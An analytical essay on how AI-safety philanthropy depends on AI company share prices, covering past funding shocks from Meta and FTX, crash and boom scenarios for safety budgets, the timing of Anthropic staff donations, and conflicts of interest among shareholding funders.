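Good Ventures, with its Facebook fortune, is the closest precedent for a foundation that depends on one technology company's share price. By July 2022, the assets available to Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that they fell by roughly half over the whole of 2022, and that Meta shares caused much of the fall but "by no means all". By March 2024 the assets had recovered about half of the loss, leaving them about 25% below their peak. Meanwhile, Moskovitz had kept selling Meta shares to diversify.

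Coefficient Giving gave away more money during the fall than before it. Its *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports more than $650 million of grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before, and in 2023 the total passed $750 million. The funder could do this because it had been spending only a small part of its assets each year and had planned to increase its grants quickly, so the fall only slowed the increase.

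Charities that had counted on faster growth still received less than they expected. The funder had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities GiveWell recommended. It gave $350 million, up from $300 million in 2021 but 30% below the plan. In *An update on GiveWell's funding projections*, GiveWell cut its forecast of the money it would receive in 2022 to between $500 million and $600 million, partly because it expected other donors to give less too.

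Berger felt partly responsible for the gap this left, because he thought announcing the $500 million plan had led some other donors to hold off. Announcing a gift can therefore do harm if other donors give less because of it and the original donor then gives less than planned. Anthropic's pledges, which are far larger and more widely known, could have the same effect.

The funder also roughly doubled its bar for global health and wellbeing. It now aimed to buy an extra year of healthy life for about $50, which implies that it had previously accepted about $100. It later cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, partly because its assets had fallen. Berger also cited GiveWell's success with other donors and better opportunities in newer programmes.

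AI safety did better. Its budget was part of a group of programmes the funder called *longtermist*, which also covered pandemics and building the community of people who work on such risks. In November 2022 the funder paused most new commitments in these areas for about six weeks, though it honoured existing ones and still made urgent grants. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how the funder chose a new bar for grants. Staff ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, sorted them into tiers and worked out the cost of funding each tier. Grants in the top four tiers would still get money, and those in the fifth would under some conditions.

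About 40% of past grants by value were in the top four tiers, and about 70% were in the top five. Karnofsky took 55% as a reasonable single figure, so nearly half the money would not have cleared the new bar. This is a larger effect than the bednet example would suggest for research grants. But the bar had risen a long way because FTX's charity had gone, Meta's shares had fallen, and many more people were asking for money. Nobody has separated the effect of the share price from the others.

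Total longtermist funding did not fall by nearly half, either. Karnofsky expected it to stay flat or rise, since money that weaker applicants lost would go to stronger ones. Staff had sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant far above the next million, so a group could still get its core budget funded under the new bar even if its expansion plans no longer qualified.

Karnofsky expected to end funding for more groups than usual, while giving them time to plan. He didn't publish the rankings. One commenter who worked on starting new charities replied that it was hard to judge what the funder would support, which made people more hesitant to start organisations that would need its money. Unclear funding standards may discourage some groups that would have met them.

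The funder's own hiring slowed too. In March 2023 it was about to look for someone to lead its work on lead poisoning, but it waited because it didn't know its future budget. The work got a dedicated budget six months later. Berger wrote that the long delay in starting this work was a mistake and that the funder should have accepted the risk of having to cut back later.

Luckily for AI safety, its largest funder in 2022 also had a large global health budget that could take most of the cuts. When a donor gives only to AI safety, any cuts fall on AI safety.

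### The end of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Foundation had given out $160 million by that September, according to a *Forbes* figure cited in the forum post *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*. The post guesses that 50% to 80% of this, or $80 million to $128 million, went to longtermist causes.

The money expected from the fund mattered even more than what it had paid out. Berger wrote that his organisation had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. When the fund collapsed, estimated total future funding for reducing catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Berger's organisation generally assumes that if a field's funding falls by 1%, the next dollar does about 1% more good. It therefore concluded that its own grants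 in these areas had become more than twice as valuable at the margin, and planned to roughly double them over the next few years.

The fund influenced other funders' grants long before it spent most of its money, because it made funding look plentiful and they lowered their bar for grants. One result was a grant for Wytham Abbey, a large building near Oxford that was meant to host conferences. After the collapse, the grant no longer met the bar, and the funder asked the charity that owned the building to sell it. If today's funders lower their bars because they expect Anthropic money, a crash could force them to undo grants in the same way, even if Anthropic's staff had not yet given any money.

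Some of the Future Fund's grantees had made plans based on money that FTX promised but never paid. Others had to return money they had already received. The harm also spread to people who had never dealt with the fund. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Phil noted that a grantee might have planned to pass on some of its money, so the people expecting it could be in trouble too.

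When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its estate can often sue to recover money it gave away while insolvent, especially if there was fraud. A fall in Anthropic's share price would not create such a claim. Jeff Kaufman, who directs detection work at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that donations of shares that Anthropic staff had earned honestly would not face clawbacks like those after FTX, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This seems right, and it makes such gifts much safer than FTX's were once a charity has received them, but it doesn't protect gifts that donors haven't made yet.

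FTX also owned part of Anthropic. According to Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for a reported $884 million, though that figure probably covers only part of the sale. The stake would almost certainly be worth tens of billions of dollars today, even after dilution from later share issues, but the estate had creditors to repay and couldn't wait. Bankman-Fried's investment did extremely well, but charity got none of the gain because FTX failed. A safety budget that depends on one donor's shares therefore depends on the donor's finances as well as the share price.

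### Todd's argument about a crash

The best-known argument that an AI crash would hurt safety work is Benjamin Todd's *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), published more than two years before Anthropic's listing. Todd expected that a crash would leave donors with less money and that the people who had warned about AI would lose credibility.

Todd noted that shares like these often crash. Nvidia's price fell by more than half in 2018, sharply at the start of the COVID outbreak in 2020, and by 60% in 2022. Its option prices implied volatility of about 60% a year, from which he estimated a 15% chance that the shares would halve within a year. By the same rough method, the chance of a 70% fall in a year is about 3%.

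Charles Dillon, a commenter, pointed out that options traders already know that shares which have soared may crash, so an earlier rise is no reason to expect a crash to be more likely than options prices imply. Todd mostly agreed. Another commenter, using a different options-market measure, estimated about a 5% chance of roughly the same fall. Even a 5% yearly chance becomes about 23% over five years, which makes the disagreement less important to a charity.

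Todd expected a fall in AI share prices to leave less money for safety, but probably to cause a smaller squeeze than in 2023. Other shares and cryptocurrency would most likely fall at the same time, so donors who had diversified would lose money too.

On current figures, the direct loss would probably be modest at first. The three funders with the clearest links to AI company shares account for about 21% of the giving expected in 2026, so if all three cut their giving by 70%, the field would lose about 15% of its funding. This estimate is probably too high, because the OpenAI Foundation plans to give away less than 1% of its stake and could keep to that plan even if its shares fell 70%.

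The field's exposure would grow if Anthropic's staff started giving $660 million a year to AI safety. That amount is a tenth of their pledges and the match, spread over ten years and valued at $83 a share. Donors tied to AI companies would then supply about 42% of the field's funding, and a 70% cut in their giving would reduce the total by about 30%. These figures exclude Good Ventures, whose remaining Meta shares would probably fall as well.

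The second kind of damage Todd described would affect money that doesn't depend on donors' shares. If AI companies crash, he thought, people who had given loud warnings would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years. Governments, which also fund safety research, might spend less on it. Todd worried about a spiral in which cuts hurt morale, low morale causes public quarrels, and the quarrels attract hostile press.

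Geoffrey Miller, a supporter of the campaign to pause AI, didn't see why a crash would turn people against AI safety, since campaigners who want AI companies to fail could hardly be embarrassed if they did. Todd replied that it would depend on the cause. If the companies crashed after the kind of accident campaigners had predicted, the campaigners would look better. If AI simply stopped improving or took longer to make money, people would ask why anyone had wanted to slow it down. He admitted that he should perhaps have been more cautious, because nobody can predict how the public will react.

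Some campaigners expect a crash to help them, because AI executives would lose political influence just as the press turned on them, and governments could then pass rules the companies had resisted. But *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that the AI safety movement could not take advantage of this, partly because its researchers and funders have worked so closely with the companies. The paper proposes funding a movement outside AI safety as a remedy.

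There is little evidence on whether a fall in AI shares affects political concern about AI risk. Nvidia's 60% fall in 2022 didn't stop AI risk from becoming a major political subject in 2023, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit and the US president signed an executive order on AI. Politicians seem to have cared more about what ChatGPT could do than about what AI shares had done the year before. But the 2022 fall was part of a general decline in technology shares, and few people took it as a verdict on AI. A crash after years of enormous spending on data centres would look much more like one.

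Advocates could make the loss of credibility worse by how they respond. One forum user, in *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble*, fears that people who predicted rapid progress will find some way to claim they were right, perhaps by saying that safety advocates had held AI back. Todd's remedy was to stop overselling what AI will do in the short term, so that the case for safety doesn't seem to depend on it. This seems sensible even if AI shares never crash. Safety groups that cite AI companies' valuations as proof of the danger stand to lose the most credibility when those valuations fall.

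A crash might also mean that less safety money is needed, depending on its cause. Later in 2024 Todd suggested that founders of new organisations should prepare for one of two futures, either fast progress with ten times as much funding or slower progress with relatively little.

### A group with 60% of its income from AI shares

Suppose a safety group spends $5 million a year. Donors who hold AI shares give it $3 million, and other donors give $2 million. The shares fall by 70%, and the donors who hold them cut their gifts by the same proportion, to $900,000. The group's income falls to $2.9 million, which leaves it $2.1 million short each year.

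If the group's reserves cover 6 months of spending, it has $2.5 million; if they cover 18 months, it has $7.5 million. Either way, it should keep about three months' spending, or $1.25 million, for notice pay and other costs in case it has to close. That leaves $1.25 million or $6.25 million to cover the gap. If the group changes nothing, the smaller amount lasts about seven months and the larger one three years.

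It would be wiser to stop hiring at once. If 15% of the staff leave each year and the group doesn't replace them, its spending gradually falls until it matches its income. The table shows how much of its reserves the group would use up on the way, depending on how donors respond:

| Donors' response | Yearly income | Reserves used while shrinking without layoffs | Are 6 months of reserves enough? | Are 18 months enough? |
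|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-share donors give 35% less | $3.95m | $0.7m | Yes | Yes |
| AI-share donors give 70% less | $2.9m | $3.2m | No | Yes |
| AI-share donors give 70% less, others 20% less | $2.5m | $4.7m | No | Yes |
| AI-share donors stop giving | $2.0m | $7.2m | No | No |

In the second case, the group with the larger reserve shrinks to 14 or 15 people over about three years and four months, without layoffs. The group with the smaller reserve has to lay off eight or nine people within about six months. If the shares recover after a year, the first group has lost about four people, while the second has lost about ten and has to find and train replacements. A group in this position would need about 11 months of reserves to avoid any layoffs.

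The first row is probably closer to what happened in 2022, when a funder that had lost 40% of its assets gave GiveWell's charities 30% less than it had planned. The last row shows what the group would face if all its donors waited for share prices to recover. Which is more likely depends on how the donors hold their money. Gifts from a donor-advised fund that has already sold its shares shouldn't fall at all.

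How badly the group suffers also depends on when it hired its staff. A 70% fall from Anthropic's price on 4 December would leave the shares at $37.80, still well above the spring 2026 tender price. If the group had based its budget on what donors could afford that spring, it might not have to cut anything, but it would be in serious trouble if it had doubled its staff in December.

All these figures assume that the group keeps its reserves in cash. If it had held them in donated shares, the 70% fall would have cut 18 months of reserves to less than six.

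## What a surge in AI share prices does to safety budgets

If AI shares rose tenfold, the donors who hold them would have far more to give, but charities would not do ten times as much safety work. Funders need people to choose the grants, and research groups need time to hire. The companies whose shares had risen would also compete for the same researchers and computing power. Because funders try to pay for the best projects first, each extra project tends to do less good than the last.

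### What a doubled budget buys

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the value of safety work is logarithmic in the amount done. Coefficient Giving makes much the same assumption. If the field's budget is *B* and a unit of work costs *c*, the field does *B*/*c* units of work. The good it does is *k* × ln(*B*/*c*), where *k* is a constant. The next dollar adds *k*/*B*.

Doubling the budget therefore halves the value of the next dollar. Higher costs don't change that value, because each dollar buys less work but each unit of work matters more. They do reduce how much work gets done. If the budget doubles while costs rise by 50%, the field does only a third more work (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33).

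| Budget | Cost of a unit of work | Work done | Good gained (doubling the work = 1) | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 0 | 1 |
| 2× | 1× | 2× | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.33× | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10× | 1× | 10× | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 10× | 1.5× | 6.7× | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 10× | 2× | 5× | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The same 50% rise in costs takes away more than half of the benefit of doubling a budget but less than a fifth of the benefit of increasing it tenfold. A small boom that pushes up researchers' pay could leave the field hardly better off.

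The logarithmic curve may be too pessimistic for a young field, because early grants can create good projects that didn't exist before. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's annual letter in March 2026 that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or in effect set up the organisation themselves. Those grants were far above its funding bar. But this takes years; MATS needed about seven to reach its present size.

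### Grantmakers and research leads

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $157 million through more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The average grant was less than $800,000, and at that size it would take more than 1,200 grants to give away $1 billion. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more.

Coefficient has responded by making larger grants with fewer checks. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than its technical safety team gave out in all of 2025. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. Larger grants save grantmakers' time, but each one that turns out badly loses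 more money. That risk seems worth taking only if transformative AI is close.

Funders also compete for the same grantmakers. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease, Berger says in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. New donors can avoid competing for staff by giving through an existing funder such as Coefficient, though its staff still have to find the projects. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that more donors join Coefficient "all the time".

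Good established groups can grow quickly. Coefficient recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double its support over the previous four years. That is more than 2.6 times as much money a year, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. If the plan works, Epoch will have grown about as fast as its budget. But Coefficient chose Epoch because it expected Epoch to grow well, and it doesn't think every organisation should try to grow this quickly.

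PierreChuzeville's scenario model estimates these limits for the whole field. In its base case, donors want to give $6.84 billion to AI safety in 2028, 31 times the 2025 total, but the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion, about four times the 2025 total. The field can't spend $6.84 billion a year until 2033, which implies that its capacity grows by about 49% a year. In the meantime, about $20 billion has to wait or go elsewhere.

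The model's starting estimate of AI safety funding, $220 million in 2025, looks too low. Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year, and it expects to commit more in 2026 than the model projects for the whole field in 2028. Part of the gap may come from the model's narrower definition of safety, and part from grants that cover several years.

The model can still help show how a higher share price would affect giving. It values the Anthropic founders' pledge at $78 billion, compared with $171 billion at the closing price on 4 December 2026. If the founders' giving rose in proportion, donors would want to give about $11 billion in 2028 instead of $6.84 billion. The field could still spend only $0.92 billion, so nearly all of the extra money would go unspent that year.

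### Pay and computing in the same boom

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so pay rises automatically when the share price does. The engineer with 4,000 Anthropic shares receives 1,000 of them a year, which were worth $83,000 at the offer price and $126,000 on 4 December. A nonprofit trying to hire her would now have to offer $43,000 a year more to be as attractive as it was before the listing.

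If salaries were half of a safety group's budget and had to double to keep up, the group's costs would rise by 50%, as in the example. Most groups' costs would probably rise less, because many of their staff accept lower pay to work on safety outside a company. Doubling may be about right for the few people who can lead a research team. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit think safety work at a big AI company, where the pay is far higher, does about as much good. Coefficient won't match the companies' offers, but it is considering changes to make its pay more competitive. Governments have the same problem, and Berger told Smith that the US and UK safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

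Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money for computing and higher salaries. This may be the best use of the money, but it means some of the rise in its grants pays for more expensive inputs, not more research. Coefficient's totals don't show how much of the rise goes to each.

A boom could also help the field hire. Once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares, some will be rich enough not to care about a nonprofit salary. Coefficient thinks many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. But an engineer with unvested shares has a stronger reason to stay as the price rises.

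AI systems could also do some of the research. Funders could then turn money into safety work much faster, because a group can buy computing power in weeks but needs years to train a research lead. Berger warns that a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety is still far from a funding plan.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

The best-known estimate of how much AI money is coming covers every cause, and AI safety would get only part of it. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools of money and assumes that their owners would want to spend 10% a year. The first pool is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in a company valued at $850 billion. The second is the Anthropic founders' giving, which assumes that they own 13% of a company valued at $900 billion and give away 80% of their stake. The third is a cautious $60 billion for Anthropic's staff.

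The table repeats her sum at two later Anthropic share prices, in billions of dollars. The later columns use the founders' actual holdings and the staff's pledges with the company match, and leave OpenAI's valuation unchanged:

| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Anthropic at $83 | Anthropic at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 113 | 171 |
| Anthropic's staff | 60 | 66 | 100 |
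| Total | 370 | 399 | 491 |
| Spending at 10% a year | 37 | 40 | 49 |

The 10% payout rate matters more than the share price. Ransohoff thought it conservative because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. But the OpenAI Foundation holds about 60% of the assets in her estimate, and the $1 billion it plans to give is less than 0.5% of its stake. If it stayed at that rate and the others paid out 10%, total giving would be $16 billion a year. If it paid out 5%, as Berger suspects it will eventually have to, the total would be $26 billion.

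The political theorist Rob Reich, who debated Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, says that wealthy people have tended to give about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $4–6 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because the rate describes people who have mostly pledged nothing, while the money in her estimate is already in a charity or pledged to one. In her high case, valuations double and donors spend 15% a year, for a total of around $100 billion.

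Spending the money would also take a lot of people. In July, Reich put Coefficient's staff at 180, and the organization is on track to give away $2 billion this year, or about $11 million per employee. At that ratio, giving away $37 billion a year would take over 3,000 people. At the Gates Foundation's ratio, it would take roughly 4,000 to 8,000. Coefficient's ratio is inflated because half of this year's total is a single commitment to GiveWell. Ransohoff thinks the country's charities could absorb the money without much trouble, since Americans already give about $600 billion a year, but she doubts there are enough projects these donors would want to fund.

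### The case for giving before the money arrives

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio argued that donors should give sooner because Anthropic's staff might soon give a great deal. Transformer summarised his reasoning: if much more money will reach the charities you care about next year, your dollars do more good now.

Suppose a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $100,000 can raise its budget by 10% this year or by 1% next year. If the good a charity does grows with the logarithm of its budget, giving this year does almost ten times as much good. Investing the $100,000 for a year at 7% hardly changes this. The charity can also use this year's money to hire the people who will spend next year's.

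The argument holds up even if the windfall is unlikely. If the charity's budget will either rise tenfold next year or stay the same, giving now is better as long as the chance of the windfall is above about 7%. A more serious problem is that whatever stops the windfall may also hurt the charity. If the alternative to the windfall is a crash in AI shares that halves the charity's budget, a dollar would do twice as much good next year after a crash as it does now, and giving now would be better only if the chance of the windfall were above about 56%. A donor who fears a crash therefore has good reason to keep some money back.

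Transformer wrote that campaigners such as PauseAI, and also MIRI, were unlikely to receive much from Anthropic shareholders. If so, a dollar given to those groups will do about as much in 2028 as it does now, and their donors have no particular reason to hurry. The same is true of any group whose work does not appeal to newly rich AI engineers.

Donors may also wait, since the tax rules let them. Fortune (2026) points out that donors get the whole tax deduction when they pay into a donor-advised fund, while the fund's provider earns fees on whatever stays there. Reich told Asterisk's audience that wealth advisers were marketing such funds to newly rich Anthropic staff as a place to keep money until they had a strategy. Berger was less worried because he understood that the funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted a figure of 15–20% but replied that providers don't publish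 the rate for each account, so the average can hide people who leave their money there for life. The young engineers Reich has in mind may well be among the slower donors. Slow donors would spread the windfall over more years, which makes it less urgent to give this month but keeps early giving valuable for longer.

Much of what Kaufman predicted has happened, though mostly not through Anthropic's staff. The known funders of AI safety gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. On the logarithmic assumption, a dollar given in 2025 did about 3.3 times as much good as one given in 2026. About half of the increase came from Coefficient, most of whose money comes from a Facebook fortune. Coefficient sped up its giving partly because it expected the Anthropic money, which had not yet arrived.

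The argument for giving early has weakened. If staff give a tenth of their pledges and the match to AI safety over ten years, at $83 a share, the field's funding would rise from about $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion a year. In that case, a dollar given now would do only about 1.4 times as much good as one given after the staff start giving.

For people who owned Anthropic shares, giving early has so far looked like a mistake. The share price rose 3.2-fold, from about $26 in the spring 2026 tender offer to $83 at the listing. Selling in the tender to fund safety work would have been better only if the field's funding rose from $1.8 billion to more than $5.8 billion by the time the shares became free to give. That looks unlikely for 2027, but nobody knew in the spring that the price would triple, and the lock-up isn't over.

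### How charities and funders are preparing

Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, published advice in February for what he called a "flush future". He suggested that people start organisations or pilot projects that could later use a lot of money, or take jobs in the field now so that they would have experience when it grew. He thought earning a high salary in order to donate it would become less valuable, but that individual political donations might become more valuable, because US law limits how much each person can give to a candidate, however rich they are. He also wanted charities to spend more on compliance and on checking the people they hire, because he expected more money and press attention.

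Most of this advice would be sensible even if the money never came. The exception is founding an organisation that only makes sense at a much larger scale. Running pilots, as Anschell suggests, reduces that risk because they cost little to stop.

Coefficient has changed its plans quickly. BusinessDay reported that Berger expected it to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, from $1 billion to about $2.25 billion. It is already on track for $2 billion this year. In his March letter, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By September, Coefficient expected to nearly triple its AI safety commitments. The head of that work explained that transformative AI may come sooner than expected and that organisations need time to prepare for new donors.

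Berger told Asterisk that donors who have cash now should probably spend faster, both to cover the gap before the new money arrives and because there may be fewer cheap opportunities afterwards. Kaufman makes a similar argument. Berger's organisation gains if donors follow this advice, but it has followed it too, with several hundred million dollars.

Some charities in other fields have been preparing for a windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. One was the phones, which cost about $15 each, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for many more of them, KSL reported. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative has concentrated on the philanthropic advisers who will help Anthropic's staff decide where to give, because he expects everyone else to approach the staff directly. For AI safety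 groups, the main obstacle is probably the need for a second tier of research managers, who are much harder to secure in advance than phones.

### Whether the money can arrive in time

Coefficient Giving wrote in the second half of 2026 that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. It has a team, led by Claire Zabel, working out what to fund if that happens. In July, Reich gave a longer timeline as his example of a fast future. He said the world may be only ten years from general AI and the abundance AI leaders expect to follow, if those leaders are right about where the technology is heading.

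Most Anthropic staff can't give their shares until about May 2027, and the founders can't give most of theirs until late that year. Suppose a donor puts shares into a donor-advised fund in the middle of 2027, their price stays the same, and the fund pays out a fixed percentage of what is left each year. Suppose also that a grant needs 18 months to become useful research, since the charity has to hire people first. The table shows how much of the money would help before powerful AI arrives:

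| Powerful AI arrives | Last useful payment | Paying 5% a year | Paying 10% a year | Paying 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Mid-2027 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mid-2030 | End of 2028 | 7% | 15% | 28% |
| Mid-2036 | End of 2034 | 32% | 55% | 81% |

If powerful AI arrives within about two years, money from Anthropic's staff and founders will mostly come too late to train anyone or build anything. Even if powerful AI arrives in 2030, a donor who pays out at a normal rate would spend most of the money too late to help. Donors who expect fast progress, as many say they do, should plan to pay out far more than 20% a year.

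The 18 months is a guess, and probably too long for some grants. Redwood Research can spend money on more computing within weeks, and an established group can hire people it already wants. Some work, such as helping governments respond to an accident, would also be useful after powerful AI arrives. But these exceptions mostly favour existing organisations, so they depend on what funders with cash pay for before the lock-up ends.

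## How holding AI shares may affect the judgement of funders and grantees

When AI shares rise, donors who hold them can give more, and they may also start to see AI companies differently. A funder whose money comes from Anthropic shares has to decide whether Anthropic is careful enough, whether governments should slow it down and whether its critics deserve a grant. Some answers would hurt the share price more than others, so the funder has a conflict of interest, even if they ignore the share price and decide well.

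Shares could affect judgement through four channels, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest:

| Channel | Who feels it | What they stand to lose | Would giving up their own shares remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth | Founders, staff, early investors | Their own money | Yes |
| Charitable wealth | Anyone who cares about the charities the shares will fund | Money for those charities | Hardly |
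| Dependence of grantees | Charities with donors at the company | Future grants | No, since they may own none |
| Social ties | Funders and researchers with friends at the company | Friendships, standing, future jobs | No |

### Personal wealth

A shareholder's wealth can affect her judgement even if she is honest. She may look harder for mistakes in an argument for slowing AI down than in one for speeding it up. If the engineer with 4,000 Anthropic shares plans to keep them all, she loses $40,000 each time the price falls by $10. The founders still have far more at stake after their pledge. One who keeps a fifth of about 243 million shares personally loses about $490 million from the same fall.

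Anthropic seems to worry about this too. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites a report that the company's interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Dario Amodei reportedly fears that such large sums will make it harder to keep employees who care about the mission.

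The question probably screens out few people. Candidates can guess which answer Anthropic wants, and some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. They are also answering about shares they don't own yet, while the pressure comes later, when the shares may be worth more than their house. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered that they would not be happy. That is less worrying than it sounds, since a person can be unhappy about losing money and still support the decision that caused the loss.

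Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. He gave up his shares by leaving, and Axios' *Scoop* reported that the first of them would have vested two months later. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

His case shows that the prospect of shares doesn't keep everyone quiet, but not how many people stay quiet because of it, and nobody counts those who remain in their jobs until the next vesting date. Most of the researchers who resigned over safety elsewhere had worked for years first, and Axios presumes that their stock had vested.

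Coxon isn't neutral about the industry either, because he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A scare that sent Anthropic's customers to OpenAI could make him richer, and strict regulation of both companies would probably make him poorer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which is more credible from him than from someone who still holds Anthropic stock.

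Wealth can also free people to criticise. An engineer with $10 million of shares she can sell doesn't need her next salary. Unvested shares probably discourage criticism more than vested ones, so the pressure to stay quiet may ease for early staff once the lock-up ends and grow for recent hires if the share price keeps rising.

Anthropic has told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of their shares, a warning quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But companies also write such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The warning establishes that the founders are allowed to put safety ahead of the share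 price, but it is weak evidence that they would.

### Money promised to charity

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, which addressed the risk that personal gain would affect their judgement. They gave up a lot of money on paper, since the share price rose almost fivefold between the spring 2026 tender offer and 4 December alone. But they were already giving away their fortune, so the transfer may have done more to strengthen that commitment than to change where the money would go.

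If the nonprofit has kept the shares since the transfer, it can make larger grants when Anthropic does well, so a couple who care about those grants still have a reason to want the price high. The nonprofit's identity is also undisclosed, so a charity that gets a grant from it may not know that the money came from Anthropic shares, and outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit has sold them.

Many staff have a larger charitable stake than personal one. An engineer who joined in 2023 with 4,000 shares can pledge 2,000 of them, and with the company match charity gets 8,000. If the price falls by $10, she loses $20,000 and her charities lose $80,000. If she is a committed altruist, the charities' loss may bother her more than her own.

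One reply is that this isn't a bias, because more money for good charities is a real benefit and she would be wrong to ignore it. The harm comes only if she gives it too much weight, and it's possible to estimate roughly how much it deserves.

Suppose an agreement to slow AI down cut AI share prices by 40%, and donors who hold AI shares cut their giving by the same proportion. Funders with clear links to AI companies account for about 21% of the AI safety money expected in 2026, so the field would lose about 8% of its funding. If Anthropic's staff were already giving $660 million a year, those funders would account for about 42% of the money, and the loss would be about 17%. If the value of money is logarithmic, as assumed earlier, a 17% cut would lose about a quarter as much value as doubling the budget would add.

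So a donor who cares only about AI safety should oppose the agreement because of its effect on the share price only if she thinks the agreement would do less good than a quarter of a doubled budget. Most people who want a slowdown think it would do much more good than that. If such a donor opposes a slowdown mainly because of lost donations, she is probably giving them too much weight.

The calculation is harder for a donor who plans to buy malaria nets with her AI shares. If the share price falls 40%, she can buy 40% fewer nets, and safer AI development doesn't make up for that unless she also counts the danger AI poses to the people who would sleep under them. Much of Anthropic's pledged stock will go to causes like hers, so many of the pledgers have a charitable reason to want a high share price and no professional reason to think about AI risk.

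### The exchange about Joe Carlsmith's shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a public post about leaving for Anthropic. Some readers thought he should have refused shares in the company. An Anthropic employee who holds shares defended keeping them.

The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most that Anthropic would match, and expected to give away most of the rest. They accepted that pledged shares are still a source of bias. But their colleagues had pledged far more to similar causes, so they would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned no shares.

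Staff pledges and the match come to about 790 million shares. If a tenth of those go to the causes an early employee favours, a $10 fall in the price costs those causes $790 million. If the employee's own gift and match come to 8,000 shares, they account for $80,000 of that loss, or one part in ten thousand. Other people's pledges account for the remaining 99.99%. That share would drop to 99% if only about a hundred people with pledges of that size shared the employee's priorities, which might be true for an obscure cause but is very unlikely for AI safety.

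The reasoning depends on the employee caring about the total given and not about who gives it, but many donors care about both. Giving away a fortune yourself is more exciting than reading that a colleague has done it, and someone who feels that way would lose a good part of their motive by giving up their shares.

If the employee is right, though, the bias affects everyone who cares about the same charities. Carlsmith would have kept almost all of the altruistic incentive even if he had refused his shares. A grantmaker who has never owned a share would have it too if she expects Anthropic's staff to pay for the projects she can't afford. Individual divestment would remove the personal stake, which in the example is $20,000 for each $10 rise in the share price, but would barely change the charitable one.

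A shared bias is also harder to correct. Consulting more advisers helps when their biases differ, because some of their errors cancel, but not when they all lean the same way. So the employee's argument is a good defence of one person keeping their shares, but it makes the problem for the field as a whole look worse. Only a fall in the field's total dependence on AI shares would reduce this incentive.

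The employee also argued that the total effect is small. They could not remember ever thinking about the share price when pushing colleagues to accept something commercially costly, and said that if their shares influenced them much, they would have tried harder to reduce their taxes. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to be suspicious but remained confident about their own case. Neither could offer more than introspection, which is poor evidence either way.

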